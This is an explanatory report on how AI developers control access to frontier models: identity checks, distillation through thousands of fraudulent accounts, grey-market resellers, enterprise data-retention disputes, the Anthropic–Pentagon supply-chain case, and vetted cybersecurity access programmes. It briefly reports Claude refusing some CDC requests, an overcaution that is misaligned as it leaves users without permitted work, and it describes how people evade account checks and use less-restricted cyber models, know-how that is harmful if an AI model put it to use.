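| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location, from the internet address | Which country the traffic comes from | Whether the user is there or is sending traffic through a server there |
| Phone number | That the user can receive a text message at that number | Whose number it is |
| Payment | That someone with a card or account in a certain country will pay | Whether the payer is the user |
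| Identity document | A name, a date of birth and usually a citizenship | Where the person lives and whom they work for |
| Live selfie | That the person at the camera matches the document | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Organisation's details | That a company with this name exists | Who owns it, and whether the applicant really acts for it |
| Ultimate ownership | Who controls the company through its shareholders | Control that appears in no register |

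The first three checks take honest users almost no effort and are fairly easy to get around. The others take more work to complete and to get around. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for details such as their legal name (*Identity verification*). An earlier version of the page, *Identity verification on Claude*, listed only what individuals need.

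All of these checks describe the account at one moment. Someone can pass them honestly and sell the login the next day.

### How the checks spread

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Without that limit, one willing person could have vouched for any number of accounts. OpenAI may also ask individual users for a copy of their ID, and it makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

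By September 2025, Anthropic already prohibited the use of Claude in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. That month, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate. This includes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can force a parent company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary could use Claude's answers to train a competing model. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called it the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major American AI company.

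Ownership can be hard to work out. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a design firm in Berlin. The Chinese company controls the design firm through the holding company, but its share of the design firm is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Anthropic's rule probably still applies, because it refers to control in general and gives majority ownership as one example. To enforce the rule, Anthropic would have to find out who owns the holding company, but the design firm's register entry might name only the holding company.

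Anthropic began introducing ID checks for ordinary consumers in April 2026, and a new privacy policy covering them took effect on July 8. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026), the policy applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, while business customers have separate terms. Anthropic doesn't check everyone. It may ask for ID, for example, when someone wants certain features or as part of a routine check.

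Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) showed that Anthropic already barred employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad, before its updated usage policy took effect on November 12. Russian media had reported the restriction as new. Meduza also showed that the list of supported countries was identical to the one from May, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications. Enforcement may have become stricter, however, because users reported new requests for ID on November 11.

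### Copying a model with 25,000 accounts

Distillation is one of the main things these checks are meant to prevent. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges in total. In a June 2026 letter to the US Senate's banking committee, it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its accusations without Anthropic's records.

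If the figures are right, the average account did very little:

- 28,800,000 exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts = 1,152 exchanges per account
- 1,152 exchanges ÷ 45 days = about 26 exchanges a day

A programmer or a student revising for an exam could easily send that many. The average account used less than 0.04% of what Anthropic's lowest rate limit permitted in May. Nine accounts running non-stop at that limit could have handled all 640,000 daily exchanges. Whoever used 25,000 accounts instead was presumably trying to avoid attention. (The average may hide big differences, with some accounts sending thousands of requests and others almost none.)

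A stricter cap wouldn't have helped much either, because the average account collected more than the 1,000 examples that can be enough for fine-tuning.

The developer has a better chance of detecting copying if it can link the accounts. Accounts that look ordinary on their own may share a payment card or a device, or send questions that follow the same template. Suppose the 25,000 accounts fell into 500 groups of 50, with each group paying with one card. The developer would then see 500 customers each sending about 1,280 requests a day. If it caught one account copying, it could investigate the other 49 in the group.

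Links between accounts can also mislead. Thousands of students may share a university's internet address, and a company may pay for hundreds of employees with one card. A shared address alone is therefore a poor reason to close an account, but a shared address, a shared card and near-identical questions together make a much stronger case. A very careful attacker leaves no links, as Sun and colleagues assume in their proof, but has to pay for separate cards, devices and addresses.

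Linking also makes identity checks more effective. If an attacker could pay real people $10 each to use their identities, 25,000 accounts would cost $250,000, or less than one cent per exchange, which a large company could easily afford. If the developer closed each account after 100 exchanges, the attacker would need 288,000 identities for the same number of exchanges. That would cost $2.88 million, or ten cents per exchange, and finding that many willing people might be harder than paying them.

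### Resellers

People in China who want Claude or ChatGPT can buy access from a reseller, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both ban the use of their models there. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants were resellers, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers advertising openly on GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram.

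The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and sends requests to the reseller's server outside China. The server forwards each request to the developer through an account registered abroad, then returns the answer. The developer sees an account and a connection from outside China, and the customer never has to pass a check.

China's grey market for Claude is hard to close down because separate businesses open accounts in bulk, rent out foreign phone numbers and find customers. Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026) summarises research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found that Claude was on sale for about 10% of the official price and that a replacement server can appear within hours of an account closing.

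Some cut-price resellers don't supply the model they advertise. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, cites an audit in which resold models scored up to 47% lower than the official ones. About 46% of the tests designed to identify a model suggested that it wasn't the one advertised. Regional bans may therefore work somewhat better than the size of the resale market suggests, because some customers who think they have bought a frontier model are using a weaker one. Customers also take a risk by using a reseller, which can read everything they send.

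OpenAI has responded by regulating resellers. Since November 20, 2026, companies have needed OpenAI's approval to give others direct access to its models. The rule doesn't apply to apps that only use a model for their own features (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*, 2026). Approved companies must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access*, 2026).

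Resellers must also cooperate on bans, so that a user banned by one can't move to another. DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a longer copy of the Huxiu article, describes OpenAI's safety identifiers as a way to identify individual users who share a reseller's API key. The identifiers help only if the reseller's own checks stop a banned user from registering again.

The rule will cause problems for b.ai, a reseller founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. Its more than two million users can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Huxiu expects b.ai either to change its business drastically or to stop selling OpenAI's models.

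Resellers that rely on false accounts are unlikely to apply for approval. But the rule now lets OpenAI close their accounts for unapproved resale without showing that any of their users did harm. The rule will probably also favour large resellers, since they can afford the compliance work. Huxiu suggests that OpenAI has reason to keep some resellers in business, because they reach customers it can't easily serve and can help it spot distillation.

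Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers or authorised resellers, and the users of any product built on Claude. Anthropic may warn users who violate the policy, or slow, suspend or end their access.

### Lawful sales in Singapore

Some Chinese companies can buy American models under their own names. After a *Financial Times* investigation, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sell AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it believes have ties to the Chinese military. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, stresses that the sales are legal. The list restricts what the Defense Department may buy, but doesn't stop American companies from selling to the firms on it.

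When the *Financial Times* published its findings in July, US export law took account of who owned the buyer for sales of advanced chips, but not for access to AI models. An American company could sell a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary access to a frontier model without a licence, but needed one to sell it the chips that such a model runs on.

Google allows sales in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its models in places where it can enforce its protections. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies everywhere.

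A developer that sells openly knows who its customers are, so it can investigate them more easily than users with false accounts. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation. Anthropic had barred Alibaba completely, but says Alibaba got in through 25,000 false accounts. Neither policy prevented the suspected copying.

A ban makes more sense if the concern is how answers are used after they leave the developer's servers. OpenAI can see that a subsidiary is asking for help with logistics software, for example, but not whether the parent company later gives that software to the Chinese military. Anthropic's argument about Chinese law mostly concerns this kind of risk, which monitoring can do little to prevent.

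### Lessons from spyware

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares these problems with earlier efforts to control spyware. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a joint list of weapons and other sensitive goods whose export they restrict. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely, so spyware companies moved. When Israel's export controls restricted QuaDream, for instance, the Israeli company used a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers.

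The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concludes that rules based on lists of countries and companies are too static. It doesn't want to abandon export controls, but it would add four things:

1. Resellers and business customers would have to disclose their real owners, all the way along the chain. The Commerce Department could start by expanding its Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on a listed company to firms it owns.
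2. The government would keep track of the executives and owners of restricted companies, in case they reappear at a new company.
3. The Treasury would screen American investment in foreign companies that develop AI for attacks.
4. The United States would coordinate its restrictions with allies.

The first proposal would help most with account checks. A developer that investigates every customer's shareholders by itself will miss many of them, and a legal duty to disclose them would at least make lying riskier, but that duty would do little about resellers that already use false names. The second proposal could catch a company set up to evade a ban, but it could also cast suspicion on people who have only changed jobs. Screening investment has little to do with who opens an account. Cooperation with Singapore would matter a lot, because Chinese companies buy access there legally.

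Access to frontier models is easier to control than access to spyware. Spyware companies wanted to sell and moved abroad to escape rules against selling. With frontier models, the buyers move, and some of the sellers would like to refuse them. A developer can also cut off a model at any time, whereas a government that has bought spyware may already have it on its own machines. Distillation makes control harder, because a user whose account has been closed can still train another model on the answers they saved.

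The US government has begun to act against companies it suspects of benefiting from distillation. A White House memorandum in April 2026 described distilling American models as a national security concern. In July, after speculation that Moonshot AI had used American companies' intellectual property to train its model Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions. Sanctioning a company would avoid the need to block each of its accounts, but the government would first need good evidence of who was behind the accounts. Most of that evidence is in the developers' records.

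### Privacy

To pass Anthropic's check, a person may have to hand over an image of their ID, a photo or video of themselves, and a template of their face. Some countries treat such templates as biometric data, which often has stronger legal protection. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this material. It has hired the company Persona to collect and store the records, but Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026). Courts and agencies can also demand the records.

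An ID check for an AI account is more sensitive than one at a bank, because the documents can link a name to private conversations. Someone who asks about an abortion or criticises their government may reasonably worry about the same company holding their passport. Storing the documents separately from the conversations reduces the danger from a single leak, but not from a legal order that covers both.

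A company can sometimes check the one fact it needs without seeing an ID. If Anthropic suspects that a user is under 18, it disables the account until the user passes an age check. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, one option is to take a selfie, from which software estimates the user's age. A selfie can't show where someone lives or who owns their employer, so regional bans need more intrusive checks.

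### Wrongful bans and missing documents

Anthropic's regional rules depend on where a person is, whom they work for and who controls that employer, and a passport is poor evidence of these. A Russian engineer who lives in Lisbon and works for a Portuguese company doesn't appear to break these rules, but may have only a Russian passport to show. In October, Meduza reported that some users said they had lost their accounts after showing Russian passports.

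Some users with Chinese passports kept their accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), but one passed a review on October 31 and then lost the account after a second review on November 12. Anthropic may have had evidence besides the passports in these cases, since access from an unsupported country can trigger a check. It had published no figures on identity checks or the resulting closures, so outsiders couldn't tell how often it made mistakes.

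Anthropic publishes totals for all its bans, most of which probably have nothing to do with nationality. In the first half of 2026, it issued 11.4 million bans and reversed 42,000. Users appealed at most about 3.5% of the bans. If all the bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and many of the closed accounts may have belonged to fraudsters. But it could still be far more than 42,000.

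A good appeals process would tell users which rule they were accused of breaking and what evidence could clear them. The engineer in Lisbon could then send a residence permit or an employment contract. But the same explanation would help a reseller work out how Anthropic had detected its accounts. As a compromise, Anthropic could name the rule and the documents that could help, without revealing the technical signs that led to the ban. Anthropic allows more than one attempt if verification fails, though some users said that they couldn't choose a different type of document or that the support pages led them back to where they started.

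Some people can't complete the check because they have never had an accepted identity document, or are refugees who have lost theirs. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards, but not student cards or employee badges. Users need the physical document and a camera. A reseller that sells false accounts can buy documents, so a stricter check may shut out more of these people while only raising the reseller's costs.

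### Where do barred users go?

Many barred users can switch to an open-weight model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. For most everyday work, a user who loses access to Claude ends up with a model a few months behind and gives up some convenience, while Moonshot AI may gain a paying customer.

A company that wants to copy a frontier model needs better answers than its own models can give, so open-weight models are a much poorer substitute for it than for an ordinary user. That gives it more reason to keep paying for false accounts. Document checks make the most sense for accounts that request access to the strongest models or show signs of copying or resale. If a developer demands a passport from everyone, many honest users may leave for models that don't require one, while organised copiers buy more passports.

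## What power do contracts and large customers hold?

Large customers such as banks, chipmakers and armies can negotiate a developer's terms, while individuals can only accept them or leave. In 2026, business customers got Anthropic to soften a rule meant to catch misuse, and the US military tried to make it drop two limits on how Claude may be used.

### What an enterprise agreement covers

An enterprise agreement is the contract under which an organisation buys a model for its staff or its products. It usually deals with six things:

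- It sets the permitted uses. Anthropic's terms for the US military, for example, were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations.
- It decides how long the developer keeps prompts and answers, and who may read them.
- It gives each side ways to check on the other. The customer may want security certificates and logs, and the developer may want help investigating misuse.
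- It limits the developer's liability. Software suppliers often cap this at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a company that pays $2 million a year and loses $50 million because an AI agent deleted its records could recover only $2 million.
- It may promise notice before a model changes or disappears, so that the customer has time to test the replacement.
- It lets the customer's administrators control employees' accounts, including closing the account of someone who leaves.

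Administrators can also apply different rules to different teams. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how an organisation whose data is not normally stored can allow storage in one workspace, a separate area with its own settings. A bank could let its programmers use Claude Fable 5.1 there and keep customers' records in workspaces limited to older models.

### How obligations weaken along the chain

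Many organisations buy AI from an integrator, a company that builds a model into its own product. Suppose a software company builds Claude into a drafting tool and sells it to a law firm. Anthropic's usage policy covers the law firm too, but Anthropic may have no contract with the firm and may not know its name. If a lawyer there uses the tool for fraud, Anthropic has to rely on the software company to act, which may not want to lose a client.

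Privacy terms don't automatically extend to a customer's own customers either. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some products built on Claude may let their business customers use the strongest models without data storage, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic.

The chain was especially weak in the military. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, got Claude through other companies' platforms. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military was running it. It would probably have learned of a violation only if somebody told it.

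### The argument over 30 days of data

Before June 2026, some organisations had zero data retention agreements, under which the developer checks prompts and answers as they pass through and then discards them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Claude Fable 5 overrode these agreements, with no way to opt out. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying on older models.

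Nvidia, the data-analysis company Palantir and other companies reportedly restricted their use of advanced models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Some demanded assurances about their data, and others limited which models their employees could use and for which tasks. Some large users had come to need zero data retention or servers cut off from the internet.

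These companies feared that developers would train models on their intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on business customers' data by default, so the retention rule didn't create that risk. But it did create others, because a chipmaker's unreleased designs could leak from the developer's servers, and Anthropic may keep data longer than 30 days for a safety investigation or if the law requires it.

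OpenAI then offered an alternative. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal, but not the prompts. The customer can keep the data on its own infrastructure or have OpenAI store it encrypted, with the customer holding the keys.

About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The Stack reports that Anthropic had consulted a group that includes security chiefs from several large American financial institutions. The new system lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software checks it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads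 them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work.

| Arrangement | Effect on the customer | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or cloud platform stores data for 30 days | Gets the newest model, but its secrets sit on another company's servers | Can compare requests over weeks and investigate complaints, but loses some cautious customers |
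| Zero retention | Leaves the developer nothing to leak, but has less evidence if an employee misuses the model | Keeps the customer, but may miss misuse spread over many requests |
| Customer stores data and Anthropic's software checks it | Keeps control of its data, but needs staff to deal with alerts | Can still look for patterns, but depends on the customer to act on them |

The third arrangement should work well against a dishonest employee or a stolen login, because an honest company wants to catch them too. It works badly if the company is the wrongdoer, because the company receives the warning. OpenAI's version is better in that case because OpenAI at least learns that there is a problem. Neither seems well suited to an attack spread across several customers if each holds only its own data.

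Pressure from business customers led Anthropic to drop its data retention requirement within three months of introducing it, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic kept some control, since its classifiers still check all traffic as it arrives and it can withdraw zero data retention from a customer if it finds misuse.

### How the Pentagon dispute began

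US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it by itself.

That autumn, the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It believed that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had other suppliers and that they would never have a veto over it.

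The dispute then escalated within two weeks:

- On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- On February 26, Anthropic refused.
- On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military.
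- On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.
- On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from certain contracts and from other contractors' work on them. According to Lawfare, only one earlier use of these powers had been publicly reported.

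The Pentagon's leverage came only partly from its own spending. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, partly because defence contractors would leave. Law firms were already advising contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

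### Two courts and two laws

On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin ruled that this covers secret attacks, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The Pentagon's risk memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company had no way to do so. A day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin set the designation aside but left the government free to stop buying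 from Anthropic.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. The government argued that the ruling did not affect the second designation, which was based on a different law (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers "any person", not only an adversary, and includes the risk that this person may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

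Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulation" alongside acts such as sabotage, she concluded that the word means deliberate deception, not the honest enforcement of limits that the government dislikes.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, before the court had decided whether to rehear the case, Morse predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

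### Is a developer's influence over its model a risk to the buyer?

The two courts didn't really disagree about how Claude works. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought that Anthropic's influence was a risk even without a secret way into military computers. Its reasoning, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in more detail, goes roughly like this:

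1. Anthropic trains Claude not to do things that Anthropic wants to prevent.
2. These restrictions have already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.
3. Anthropic can't change a copy that the Pentagon already has, but the Pentagon will need newer versions, and Anthropic shapes each of them.
4. Anthropic could therefore deny the Pentagon something it needs through the way it trains a later version.
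5. The law is concerned with what a supplier does to its product, so good intentions make no difference.

The third step is important, because a frozen copy soon falls behind. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on its list of specially controlled models on June 9, Fable 5.1 on August 31 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. An organisation that kept the June version would have been two versions behind after five months. (These are commercial models, and military versions may follow a different schedule.)

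The evidence for the second step is weaker. Claude once refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it, so it might notice new refusals and keep the old version for a while, though no test can cover every situation in a war.

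The majority also relied on an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, and the Pentagon worried that Anthropic might stop its software from working. News reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. If such a question can help get a supplier excluded, other suppliers have a reason not to ask how customers use their models.

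The biggest difficulty with this reasoning is that it applies to every developer. OpenAI and Google also decide how to train their next models, and Lin noted that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. Anthropic differed mainly in refusing the Pentagon's terms. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree or be labelled a security threat.

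At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). But not buying Claude wouldn't have kept it out of systems that other contractors build for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that checking how every contractor used Claude would be slow and expensive, and that a complete break was reasonable. Still, the Pentagon's worry seems a much better reason for choosing another supplier, and for telling contractors to do the same in their military work, than for calling a company a threat to national security.

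### Who should have the final say?

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military can't plan properly if a key supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and supported the government in court.

Zexun Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, makes a more general case for letting deployers, the organisations that put AI to use, make decisions. Suppose a company's computers fail, and someone asks its AI agent to give an outside engineer access to them. The developer can train the model to be cautious but doesn't know who in the company may approve the access or when it should end. Wang thinks the company should decide, since it knows the circumstances and will have to deal with the consequences.

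Wang compares developers and deployers on six criteria, including knowledge of the local situation and the danger of concentrating power, and rates deployers higher on five. These ratings are Wang's own judgement. Developers do better at spotting dangerous abilities early, so Wang would let them decide whether to release a model at all and leave ordinary business actions to deployers. This division would need a system for recording who approved each action, and Wang promotes such a system.

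Governments also differ on this. Singapore's framework for AI agents holds the organisations that deploy them accountable. The EU puts more duties on developers, although deployers must still supervise how they use high-risk systems.

Some deployers are careless, which is one objection to giving them the final say. Wang replies that developers can set minimum safeguards and let each organisation add its own rules. A harder problem is that the organisation making the decision may not be the one harmed by it. A bank loses money if its agent pays the wrong person, so it has good reason to be careful. If the military uses AI for surveillance or to choose targets, much of the harm falls on people who have no say in the contract.

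Anthropic knows things about Claude's reliability that a buyer may miss, but that doesn't make it the right body to decide what the military may do. Nobody elected it, and its rules can change whenever its management or commercial interests do. It would be sensible for developers to say what their models can't do safely, and for legislators to decide which surveillance and weapons are acceptable. Without such laws, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" lets the buyer decide a great deal.

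### Personal accounts at work

Enterprise agreements cover only the accounts that an employer provides. If a bank has negotiated zero retention but an employee pastes a client's file into a personal Claude account, consumer terms apply and Anthropic will store the file. Anthropic already stored prompts and answers from consumer accounts before it introduced the 30-day rule for businesses.

The bank has no record of this and can't close the account when the employee leaves. Anthropic sees a private customer and may not know where that person works. Neither has an easy way to enforce the bank's contract.

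This also makes personal accounts hard to count. In a June 2026 IBM survey that Wang cites, two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems that they didn't fully control. This suggests that gaps in control are common, but the figure covers much more than personal accounts, so it doesn't show how many employees use their own.

Employers can block AI services on their own networks. After Trump's order in February, the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewalls against Anthropic's tools. Such a firewall can block official and personal accounts on office computers, but not on an employee's phone using mobile data. An approved tool that employees like would probably do more than a firewall to keep work off personal accounts, but that is harder to provide when the company's lawyers have ruled out the best models.

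## Who chooses the organisations that get the strongest models first?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered some models only through trusted access, in which a developer gives a model, or a less restricted version of it, to users it has vetted. At first the two companies chose these users themselves. From June, the US government also took part in choosing them, under rules it had not published by mid-October.

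### Why give defenders a head start?

Defenders need the extra time because their task is bigger than the attackers'. An extortionist who wants to stop a city's water pumps needs only one flaw in the software that runs them. The software's maker has to find as many flaws as possible, fix them and get every water company to install the fixes. With a head start, the maker can remove many of the flaws before the extortionist has a comparable model.

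Anthropic gave this reason in April for withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Willison (2026) agreed on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

The argument depends on attackers being behind. If they already have a model that is just as good, a restriction hurts only the defenders who aren't on the list. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. According to AISI, open-weight models lag in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, which is somewhat shorter.

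Defenders also have to be able to fix the flaws they find. Finding flaws without repairing them makes nobody safer, and keeping a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous.

The head start ends early if, for example, the model's weights, an approved user's login or the list of flaws leaks. Anthropic's partners use Mythos through its API or a cloud platform, so they don't hold the weights. Anthropic can disable a stolen login, but the list of flaws can't be recovered once it leaks.

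The need to prevent leaks conflicts with the wish to help as many defenders as possible. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance of letting an attacker in during the head start, and that these risks are independent. With *n* organisations, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

*P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ*

This gives 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. The 1% is only an assumption, and a single stolen login might do little damage. But the calculation shows why a developer would check an organisation's security before adding it to the list.

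### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use in total, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

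On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours big suppliers. A small hospital wouldn't pass it, but would benefit if its software suppliers did.

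The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic's own researchers used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. They found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers repaired both.

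The first 50 or so partners found their 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, or about 200 each. At ten repairs a week, a partner would need 20 weeks to fix its 200, and the model would keep finding more. Anthropic's June announcement gave no total for repairs but described checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck.

Fixing flaws may depend less on restricted models than finding them does. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8, had been behind more than 2,100 patches in three weeks. These weren't Glasswing's repairs, so they can't be subtracted from the 10,000. But they suggest that many defenders could fix flaws with a publicly available model if someone told them where the flaws were.

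In August, Anthropic began helping more defenders without adding them all to the list. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that business customers can use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive a description of each flaw and a suggested repair, but can't ask the model to write an attack. A description of a flaw can also help an attacker, so the safety of this arrangement depends partly on whether customers own the code they submit.

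On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. The program now has three tiers, all with access to Claude Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing's members were to move into one called Specialized Access. Anthropic had picked Glasswing's members itself, but access is now at least partly by application.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

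OpenAI's Daybreak, launched in May, was open to more applicants from the start. CyberScoop described three tiers: the ordinary GPT-5.5, a version for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and was meant for specialists such as people companies hire to attack their own systems.

In August, OpenAI replaced these with two tiers of approved access, open to individuals as well as organisations. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that block some honest security work. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

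The difference between the two is large. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login:

| Model and type of access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

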